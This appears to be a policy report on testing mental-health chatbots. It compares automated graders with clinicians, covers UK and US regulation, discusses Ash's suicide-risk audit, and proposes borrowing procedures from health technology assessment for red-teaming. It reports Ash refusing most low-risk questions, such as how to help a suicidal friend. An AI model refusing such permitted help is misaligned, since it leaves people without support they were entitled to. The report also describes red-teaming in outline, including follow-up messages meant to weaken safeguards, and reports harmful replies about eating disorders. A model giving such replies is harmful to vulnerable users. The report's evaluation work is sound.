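An early automated grader shows why people need to check the results. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), the grader gave its top rating, "best practice", 88 per cent of the time, while 15 clinicians gave that rating 46 per cent of the time. The clinicians rated chatbots' behaviour as actively damaging in 7 per cent of cases, and the grader never did. A developer that relied on the grader would have thought its chatbot much safer than the clinicians did.

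The team then had the grader answer up to 35 short questions, mostly yes or no, instead of giving it the whole scoring guide at once. The questions start with the most serious harms in each area. Belli and colleagues found that this made both people and models more consistent. The format also shows which question a chatbot failed. In Bentley and colleagues' later study, the grader's chance-corrected agreement with the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.81, slightly higher than the 0.77 among the clinicians themselves.

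The grader still missed some serious failures. It caught between 77 and 85 per cent of the behaviour that most clinicians considered potentially very harmful, depending on which model did the grading. If the misses were random, a developer could allow for them. At a catch rate of 77 per cent, finding no failures in 3,000 conversations would suggest a failure rate below about 0.13 per cent, instead of 0.1 per cent with a perfect grader. But if the grader always misses the same kind of harm, as content filters did with nearly all of the harm to disabled people, grading more conversations will not show how common that harm is.

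An AI grader's accuracy may also change as chatbots do. GPT-4o's grades had an agreement of 0.92 with clinicians' for conversations with GPT-4o, but 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. Each figure is based on only 30 conversations, and a model may grade its own replies more accurately. However, in practice rounds the clinicians had also found longer, more complicated replies harder to rate consistently. Developers should probably repeat the check against clinicians when a new model writes very differently.

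The simulated users were less convincing than the grading. Clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' writing at an average of 2.89 out of 5 and complained that it was repetitive. In one conversation the model refused to play the user. The clinicians' rating of suicide risk matched the intended level 72 per cent of the time, but their rating of how openly the user talked about it matched only 37 per cent of the time. A chatbot is most likely to miss the risk when a user only hints at it, and a test cannot reliably measure how often that happens if the simulated users do not hint when they should.

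Clinicians may not be the best judges of realism either. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians are used to therapy sessions, whereas people tend to write to chatbots more directly. Someone who has confided in a chatbot during a crisis would know more about this and could correct a few scripts. Such people could also identify what the test leaves out. VERA-MH is available only in English, its simulated users mainly reflect American life, and its designers left out race for fear that the model would produce stereotypes. It therefore cannot show whether a chatbot treats members of a particular ethnic group worse.

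### What people still have to read

Simulations leave people with less to read, but a larger share of it is harmful. In Bentley and colleagues' study, each clinician read about 45 conversations, and 24 per cent of their ratings were for potentially serious harm. Ordinary chatbot conversations would contain far less. Pendse and colleagues expect that as programs take over routine red-teaming, people may be left with the extreme cases that programs handle badly.

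Checking a grader shows why this happens. Suppose the grader finds no failures in 3,000 conversations, and experts reread a random 300 of them, which takes ten hours at two minutes each. If they agree with every verdict, they can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. To support a claim that it is below 0.1 per cent, they also need to know what share of failures the grader catches. They can find out efficiently by giving it 100 or so conversations that experts have already judged dangerous. Reading these takes little more than three hours, but all of them are harmful.

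Experts should read harmful and harmless conversations in a mixed order. This makes a session easier to bear and shows how often the grader raises false alarms. Developers could keep the failures experts have already confirmed and reuse them with later graders, so that nobody has to produce them a second time. Developers will still need some new examples, because the old ones do not include the mistakes of new models.

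When budgeting a tester's work, developers should consider the hours, how many harmful replies the tester reads, how many the tester has to elicit, and whether the replies concern something the tester has lived through. Three hours of reading about suicide attempts may be harder on a tester than ten hours of mostly ordinary conversations.

### Child sexual abuse material

The law restricts who can test whether an AI model will produce sexual images of children, however willing and well protected the testers are. A developer can find out whether its safeguards work only by trying to get past them, and if it succeeds it has created an illegal image. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) explains that the risk of criminal liability has prevented developers in the UK from doing this testing. A government memorandum published by UK Parliament adds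 that developers therefore cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

The government announced a plan to change this in November 2025. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) proposed changes to the Crime and Policing Bill that would allow testing for child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Authorised testers could include technology companies and child-protection charities. CARE cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that AI-generated abuse material had doubled in a year. The foundation is one of the few organisations allowed to search for such images.

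The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a "Technology Testing Defence", under which the Secretary of State may permit organisations to possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as testing. The Act does not name any testers, so ministers must first make regulations that authorise them. A related section, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it a crime to make or possess a tool designed to produce such images. In August 2026, the official text still marked that section as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force. Without authorisation, a tester who produced an abuse image would still risk prosecution, even if they did so to make a model safer.

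Authorisation would solve the legal problem, but a small group of people would repeatedly see some of the worst material a model can produce. Some of the charity staff may already see similar images in their other work, so any limit on exposure should cover both jobs. Survivors of abuse would not need to see the images. They could advise on other lawful tests, such as how a chatbot should respond to a child who says that someone is hurting them.

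## Which parts of health technology assessment transfer to AI testing?

AI developers could adopt NICE's approach to written submissions and declared interests almost unchanged. Scoping, published reasons and reassessment would need changes, and the appeal process would mostly not work. NICE separates the people who give evidence from those who decide, but this achieves little if the company selling the chatbot makes the decision.

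Four differences between drugs and chatbots cause most of the difficulty in applying health technology assessment to AI testing. A drug has a stated use and a defined group of patients, whereas people use a chatbot for almost anything. A drug stays the same for years, while developers change their models every few months. Developers also judge their own models, whereas outside bodies assess drugs. Finally, testers have to attack a chatbot as well as assess it, because some of its faults appear only when somebody provokes them.

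| Element of HTA | Does it transfer? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping with affected people | With changes | A chatbot has no single use or patient group |
| Written submissions | Almost as it is | Many companies may ask the same small charities |
| Declared interests | As it is | Declaring an interest does not remove it |
| Separate roles for evidence and decision | In part | The developer decides whether to release the model |
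| Published reasons | With changes | Some details would help people misuse the model |
| Appeal | Mostly not | The developer may replace the model before the appeal ends |
| Reassessment | With changes | It has to happen far more often |

### The chatbots that regulators already assess

Regulators in the UK and the United States already treat some chatbots as health products. Whether they assess a chatbot depends largely on what its maker says it is for. In the UK, an app is a medical device if its maker claims that it diagnoses, treats or manages a mental health condition. NCPS's *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies* explains that such an app must meet safety standards and that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) monitors it once people are using it. A product sold as a wellbeing tool may not have gone through the same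 checks, according to Health Tech World's *MHRA issues digital health app guidance*.

Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, is hard to place on either side of this line. Slingshot trained it on psychotherapy data, and the company's researchers called it "an AI therapist" in their instructions for screening its conversations. But on Ash's website, in a copy published by the FDA, Slingshot tells users that Ash is not designed to treat or diagnose disorders and is not built for crises. Aguilar reports in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?* (2026) that Slingshot withdrew Ash from the UK in January 2026 over concerns that it broke regulations there. The same month, Pye reported in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (2026) that OpenAI had not yet launched its health product in Britain. People there could still discuss the same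 problems with ordinary ChatGPT.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a similar distinction when its Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The chair began by excluding AI tools that are broadly available to the public, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). By then, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. It had still not approved a psychotherapy chatbot by early February 2026, according to the consumer group Public Citizen (2026).

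The committee therefore discussed an imaginary product, a chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Because the FDA had specified the condition, the patients and the prescriber, members could say fairly precisely what evidence they wanted. They asked for trials that compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list, measures of daily functioning as well as symptoms, and figures on how often it misses a safety problem. They also wanted the maker to watch for overuse and changes in performance after release.

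The FDA then asked about broader hypothetical uses, first sale without a prescription, then diagnosis without a clinician, then use for several conditions. It also asked about patients aged 21 or younger. The committee saw more risk in each of these and wanted stronger evidence. ChatGPT is already available for broader use than any of them, since people of nearly any age can use it for any condition without a diagnosis, but the discussion did not cover it.

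UK regulators are still working out how to assess digital mental health products. The MHRA and NICE have run a joint programme on them since May 2023, with advice from people with lived experience. MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* lists a British standard for clinical studies of these products, due in early 2027. The standard will cover comparison groups, follow-up periods and how to measure safety. But BACP, a professional body for counsellors, argues in *Our call for clearer AI regulation in mental health* that current rules on AI in healthcare offer too little clarity and too few safeguards.

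### Scoping

A NICE scope covers one technology for one group of patients. An AI developer cannot list every condition its users have, but it can write a scope for a harm, meaning a kind of behaviour and the people it endangers. A scope for replies that encourage disordered eating would apply to any company's chatbot and would outlast several models. Charities and former patients would then need to do this scoping work only once, with an occasional review.

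This kind of scope would also avoid the argument over what a product is for. To meet NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018), a voluntary set of 21 standards for products the NHS might buy, a company has to describe its product's intended purpose and target population. NICE adds that the stated purpose should reflect how people are likely to use the product. For a general chatbot, likely use includes conversations the company's terms discourage, so a developer should not be able to exclude suicidal users by saying it never meant to serve them.

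The same framework shows how a fixed list of concerns can become outdated. NICE last updated it in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Its standard on vulnerable groups mainly concerns who can contact these users through the product and how the company moderates messages between them. It does not cover harmful statements by the software itself. The omission was reasonable in 2022, but an assessor who followed the standard closely today could miss the main danger.

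NICE fixes its scopes before the company submits evidence, but the scope for AI red-teaming has to stay open because part of the red-teamers' job is to find harms it left out. The organisers could reserve some testing time for unlisted harms and add any they confirm to the next version of the scope.

Affected people also need to be involved before anyone writes the tests. In its framework, NICE asks companies how intended users took part in designing, developing or testing a product. But a company could meet this standard by asking a few patients whether its app was easy to use.

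### Submissions, interests and reasons

NICE's submission form could be adapted for AI testing with few changes. Patient organisations can already use it to describe what trials failed to measure. In an AI version, respondents could describe which situations the usual tests miss, how a harmful reply affected someone, and what a better reply would have been. Before publishing the submissions, the organisers would have to remove any details that could help people misuse a model.

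The greater problem is the burden on charities. In *As health technology assessment evolves so must its approach to patient involvement*, Facey points out that patient groups may have to contribute to several assessments in a short time, generally without payment from the HTA body. If half a dozen AI companies each asked them about every new model, the burden would be much worse. A single submission on each harm, shared among the companies, would reduce it.

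An open invitation also tends to attract people with commercial interests. At least six of the 16 public presentations at the FDA's meeting came from companies, including Slingshot, whose speaker wanted wellness chatbots to remain classed as low-risk. Only one came from a patient organisation, whose director, Sneha Dave, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices because many teenagers and young adults with chronic conditions use them. The organisers of an AI assessment should therefore seek out and pay the groups they most need to hear from.

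The rule on declaring interests transfers unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the product being a drug. Testers, raters and charities should declare fees, research grants and free model access from any AI company, and shares in one, including competitors of the company whose model is being tested. It would be sensible for declarations to cover more than the 12 months that NICE asks patient organisations about.

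Published reasons need one change for AI testing: the developer should leave out the dangerous prompts. It should publish the rest when it releases the model, including how serious the assessors thought each failure was, because an explanation that appears months later may concern a model that hardly anyone uses.

### Who decides, and who can appeal

Nobody in a NICE appraisal has the sole job of finding fault with the drug. The closest role belongs to the academic group that checks the company's evidence, including for weaknesses in the calculations. AI testing needs attackers as a separate role. They should not rate their own results, because someone who has spent an hour trying to provoke a harmful reply will want the attempt to have succeeded.

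Separating the final decision from the company is harder, because chatbots reach the public without going through a buyer like the NHS. An outside panel could instead decide only whether a model meets a published standard for a particular harm. The developer could still release a model that failed, but the panel's finding would be public.

Speakers at the FDA's meeting disagreed about how much of the testing outsiders should do. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth developed a therapy chatbot, thought developers must keep testing their own products because the models change so fast, and that the FDA should audit how they do it. Two speakers from MIT wanted the FDA to require companies to give independent researchers, clinicians and patients a way to test the models and help design safety benchmarks. The MIT proposal would transfer well to general chatbots, because an outside panel could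 repeat a test whenever the model changed, without waiting for the company's results.

The MHRA is trying something between the two. In a newsletter about the next phase of its work with NICE, the MHRA (2026) describes plans for an "AI airlock", where companies will be able to try out new evaluation tools with the regulator, NICE and a network of experts. This phase has £2 million from the charity Wellcome and runs until autumn 2028. The airlock is for digital mental health technologies, so regulators will gain experience of testing these products, but it may not cover the general chatbots that most people use.

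Appeals transfer badly because they are slow. At NICE, consulting on the scope and waiting for submissions alone take 12 weeks, long before an appeal could begin. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and reported on Mythos 5.1 that September. By the time a charity won an appeal about the first model, the company might have replaced it.

For someone who disputes a result, a quick retest by different raters would be more useful than a slower appeal. An appeal could still make sense for definitions of harm and severity ratings, because these would apply to many models. If a panel rated pity towards disabled people as a minor harm, disabled people's organisations should be able to appeal to someone outside the panel.

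### Reassessment

When a promising digital product lacks evidence, NICE can recommend it for early use while the company collects more data, with a plan that lists what the committee still needs to know. *Strength of Evidence to Support Decision-Making* (Hopkin, Coole and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine NICE evaluations of 30 digital mental health products, some of which NICE considered for more than one group of patients. NICE made only two recommendations for routine use, compared with 20 for use while the company gathered evidence and 20 for use in research only.

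This is a better model for AI than a single decision before release. A developer could first offer a new feature to a limited number of adults and publish the questions it must answer before expanding access. NICE also describes running software in "silent mode", where it processes real information but nobody acts on the output. A developer could have a new model draft replies to stored conversations from users who had agreed to this, and compare the drafts with the old model's replies before any user saw them.

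In its framework for AI products, NICE asks the company and the assessor to agree how they will measure performance after each update, detect a decline for particular groups, and decide whom to tell. NICE expects a new evaluation if the product's intended purpose changes. That condition is too narrow for a general chatbot, because an update can make the chatbot more dangerous without changing its purpose.

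In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) gave three successive OpenAI models the same ten prompts about eating disorders, 100 times each. GPT-5 gave harmful replies 18 per cent of the time, GPT-5.1 58 per cent and GPT-5.2 54 per cent, so an assessment of GPT-5 would have been a poor guide to the next two. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot, a competitor, and they used a language model to rate the replies. They also tested the models without ChatGPT's other safeguards, and OpenAI has since released newer models. But they used the same method for all three models, so these weaknesses do not easily explain why the figures differ so much.

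A fixed test can also stop distinguishing between models. On an older set of plainly unsafe requests, every model that Stamatis and colleagues tried gave a safe answer at least 99.9 per cent of the time. That test can still reveal a serious regression.

Some doubt that reassessment can keep up. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, told the FDA's committee that evaluating systems that change constantly is nearly impossible, particularly for an agency short of staff. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen wanted companies to show before approval how they would deal with changes in a model's behaviour. Both were talking about products that the FDA might authorise. For general chatbots, which nobody authorises, the alternative to imperfect retesting is no retesting by anyone outside the company.

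### What 20,000 real conversations revealed

Testing also has to continue after release because real users say things that testers do not think of. In the main part of their study, Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 conversations with Ash from users who had agreed to let researchers use their data. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot, and an ethics board at New York University approved the study.

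Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. The chatbot can give crisis contacts, and a separate detector reads the user's messages and displays a banner with contacts if it finds a risk. For the audit, a language model screened every conversation four times. Clinical psychologists then read the conversations that the language model flagged but the detector missed.

| Stage | September 2025 | December 2025 |
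|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Times out of four the language model had to flag a conversation | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by Ash's detector | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis contacts from either safeguard | 3 | 0 |

The detector missed at least 80 conversations involving a risk of suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot gave crisis contacts in 77 of them. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. One user had invented a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm and how close they were to acting on them. When the user later wrote only in the code, the detector did not flag the messages, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis contacts. A person writing test prompts would probably not have invented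 such a code.

Stamatis and colleagues report three failures in 20,000 conversations, or 0.38 per cent of the 800 that the language model flagged, and describe this as a lower bound. Nobody read the 19,200 conversations that the language model had not flagged often enough. If the model missed the same indirect signs as the detector, the detector's failures in those conversations would not appear in the figures. Even if independent clinicians read a random 1,000 of these conversations and found no failures, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent, or about 57 more failures. The improvement between September and December is also uncertain, because a conversation needed more flags to reach the psychologists in the second round.

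The audit counted whether a user received crisis contacts, not whether the reply was good. A reply that contained both a helpline number and dangerous advice would pass the audit but fail the researchers' tests, which explains part of the gap between their results. On test prompts about suicide and self-harm, Ash's model gave harmful replies 0.4 per cent of the time, rising to 10 per cent after a follow-up message meant to weaken its safeguards. Stamatis and colleagues argue that tests can misjudge how a product performs in real use, but they ran the tests without the detector and used a different measure from the audit.

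To its credit, Slingshot published enough detail for readers to notice these problems. Its researchers describe each of the three failures and argue that they were closer to "edge cases" than true misses. An assessor with no stake in the product might have agreed, but might also have checked the unflagged conversations first. The audit covered only suicide and self-harm, so it can't support any conclusion about eating disorders or delusions.

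Users and clinicians can report problems that an audit was not designed to find. The MHRA has changed its Yellow Card website to make clear that people can report faults in digital mental health products there, as well as side effects of medicines. General chatbots need a similar reporting system that no single company owns, because a user who has been harmed may not want to report it to the developer.

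### Does the comparison mislead?

There is a good case that HTA is the wrong precedent altogether. An HTA committee asks whether a treatment's benefits justify its cost for a known group of patients, whereas a red team searches for faults that nobody yet knows about. NICE can reasonably recommend a drug with serious side effects if the drug helps enough people. A developer that borrowed this reasoning could excuse dangerous replies to suicidal users because its model helps millions of people with homework.

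HTA also comes late in a drug's development. By the time the NHS pays for a drug, a medicines regulator has normally judged it safe enough to license. Most general chatbots go through no such check, so copying HTA alone would leave out the safety check that normally comes before it.

HTA has not been especially good at uncovering harm in digital mental health either. Hopkin and colleagues reviewed NICE evaluations that drew on 78 studies. Of these studies, 60 met their main goal, but only 34 reported how they had dealt with adverse events. NICE listed better evidence on adverse events as essential in four of seven plans for further research. Computer security specialists have more experience than HTA bodies in searching for hidden faults, as do drug safety monitors in detecting rare harms among millions of users.

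This objection is right about the search itself. But a red team has limited time, so someone must choose which harms to look for and which users to imagine. When the team finds something, someone must judge how serious it is and whether it should delay a release. An expert in breaking software has no particular qualification to answer these questions. Patients helped to answer them when they told researchers about fatigue, or told NICE why they wanted to postpone surgery.

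Early HTA was closer to red-teaming than today's drug appraisals. The US Office of Technology Assessment looked for unintended, indirect and delayed effects on patients, their families and society. Facey describes how HTA bodies later dropped most of this work because EU law required decisions soon after a medicine was licensed, so assessments had to become faster.

AI testers also have to weigh benefits against harms, which HTA bodies have long experience of doing in public. Stamatis and colleagues tested chatbots on 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded by risk. Ash gave almost no direct answers to the most dangerous questions, as one would hope. But it directly answered only 27 per cent of low-risk questions, such as how to help a suicidal friend, and 5 per cent of very low-risk ones, such as requests for national statistics. GPT-5 directly answered 89 and 100 per cent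 of these, respectively. A test that counts only harmful replies would give a good score to a chatbot that refused to help a worried friend.

Developers should therefore take their attack methods from security specialists and use HTA's procedures to decide what to look for, how serious the findings are and what to tell the public. They should not copy HTA's cost threshold, which exists to divide a fixed budget.

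### An illustration: eating-disorder harms

In this invented example, several developers pay into a common fund, which a university uses to assess whether chatbots encourage eating disorders. The university recruits a panel of 12: five people who have recovered from an eating disorder, two relatives, three clinicians and two lay members, one of whom chairs. All declare their interests, and the university pays them for their time.

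**Scoping.** The panel publishes a draft list of harms and gives charities and the public 28 days to comment. It then agrees how severe each harm is, before anyone sees a model's results. The list includes advice on extreme dieting and on concealing an illness. It also includes refusing to talk about food with someone following a recovery meal plan, so that a chatbot cannot pass the test by avoiding the subject.

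Clinicians and recovered panel members outline the situations to test. Professional red-teamers who have never had an eating disorder carry out the attacks, and language models play most of the ordinary users. The red-teamers spend a quarter of their time looking for harms that these situations don't cover. In one of these sessions, a red-teamer plays a runner who mentions skipping lunch all week, and the chatbot praises the runner's discipline.

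An automated grader checks 3,000 conversations. People then read 400 replies, made up of the ones it flagged, everything from the open sessions, and a random sample of the rest. A clinician and someone who has been well for several years rate each reply separately, without knowing which model wrote it. Six raters share the work, and at two minutes a reply, each reads for about four and a half hours over three sessions. Raters may refuse any subject. The grader and the clinician both judge the reply to the runner acceptable, but the rater who once had anorexia calls it dangerous.

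The raters disagree about the chatbot's praise. If they had disagreed about a physical danger, the reply would have counted as harmful until a doctor checked it. For a disagreement about praise, they first read each other's reasons. The clinician still thinks that most runners would find the reply harmless, so the case goes to the panel. After discussion, the panel decides that a chatbot should not praise someone's discipline when they have just said they are missing meals. One member objects that adults should be free to seek encouragement for a diet.

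The panel reports that the model falls short on this point and publishes the scope, everyone's interests and payments, how often the raters agreed, the kinds of failure they found and the dissenting member's reasons. Only the developers receive the prompts. The panel cannot block a release, but the developers have agreed to publish a reply before releasing the model. A developer or charity that disputes the finding has two weeks to ask for different raters. Anyone who disputes the definition of harm can challenge it at the yearly review of the scope, where people from outside the panel hear the case.

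The university repeats part of the assessment, a short automated test, for each new model and whenever a developer changes the chatbot's memory, standing instructions or settings for teenagers. If harmful replies rise by more than five percentage points, the university brings back the raters. The increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have been well above that threshold. If users complain about a harm that is not on the list, the whole panel returns, because the scope may be wrong. Setting the first scope takes about three months, but the automated test takes less than a day, so most updates need no long delay. The university adds several versions of the runner's conversation to that test, including some in which the user has not skipped any meals and deserves the praise.
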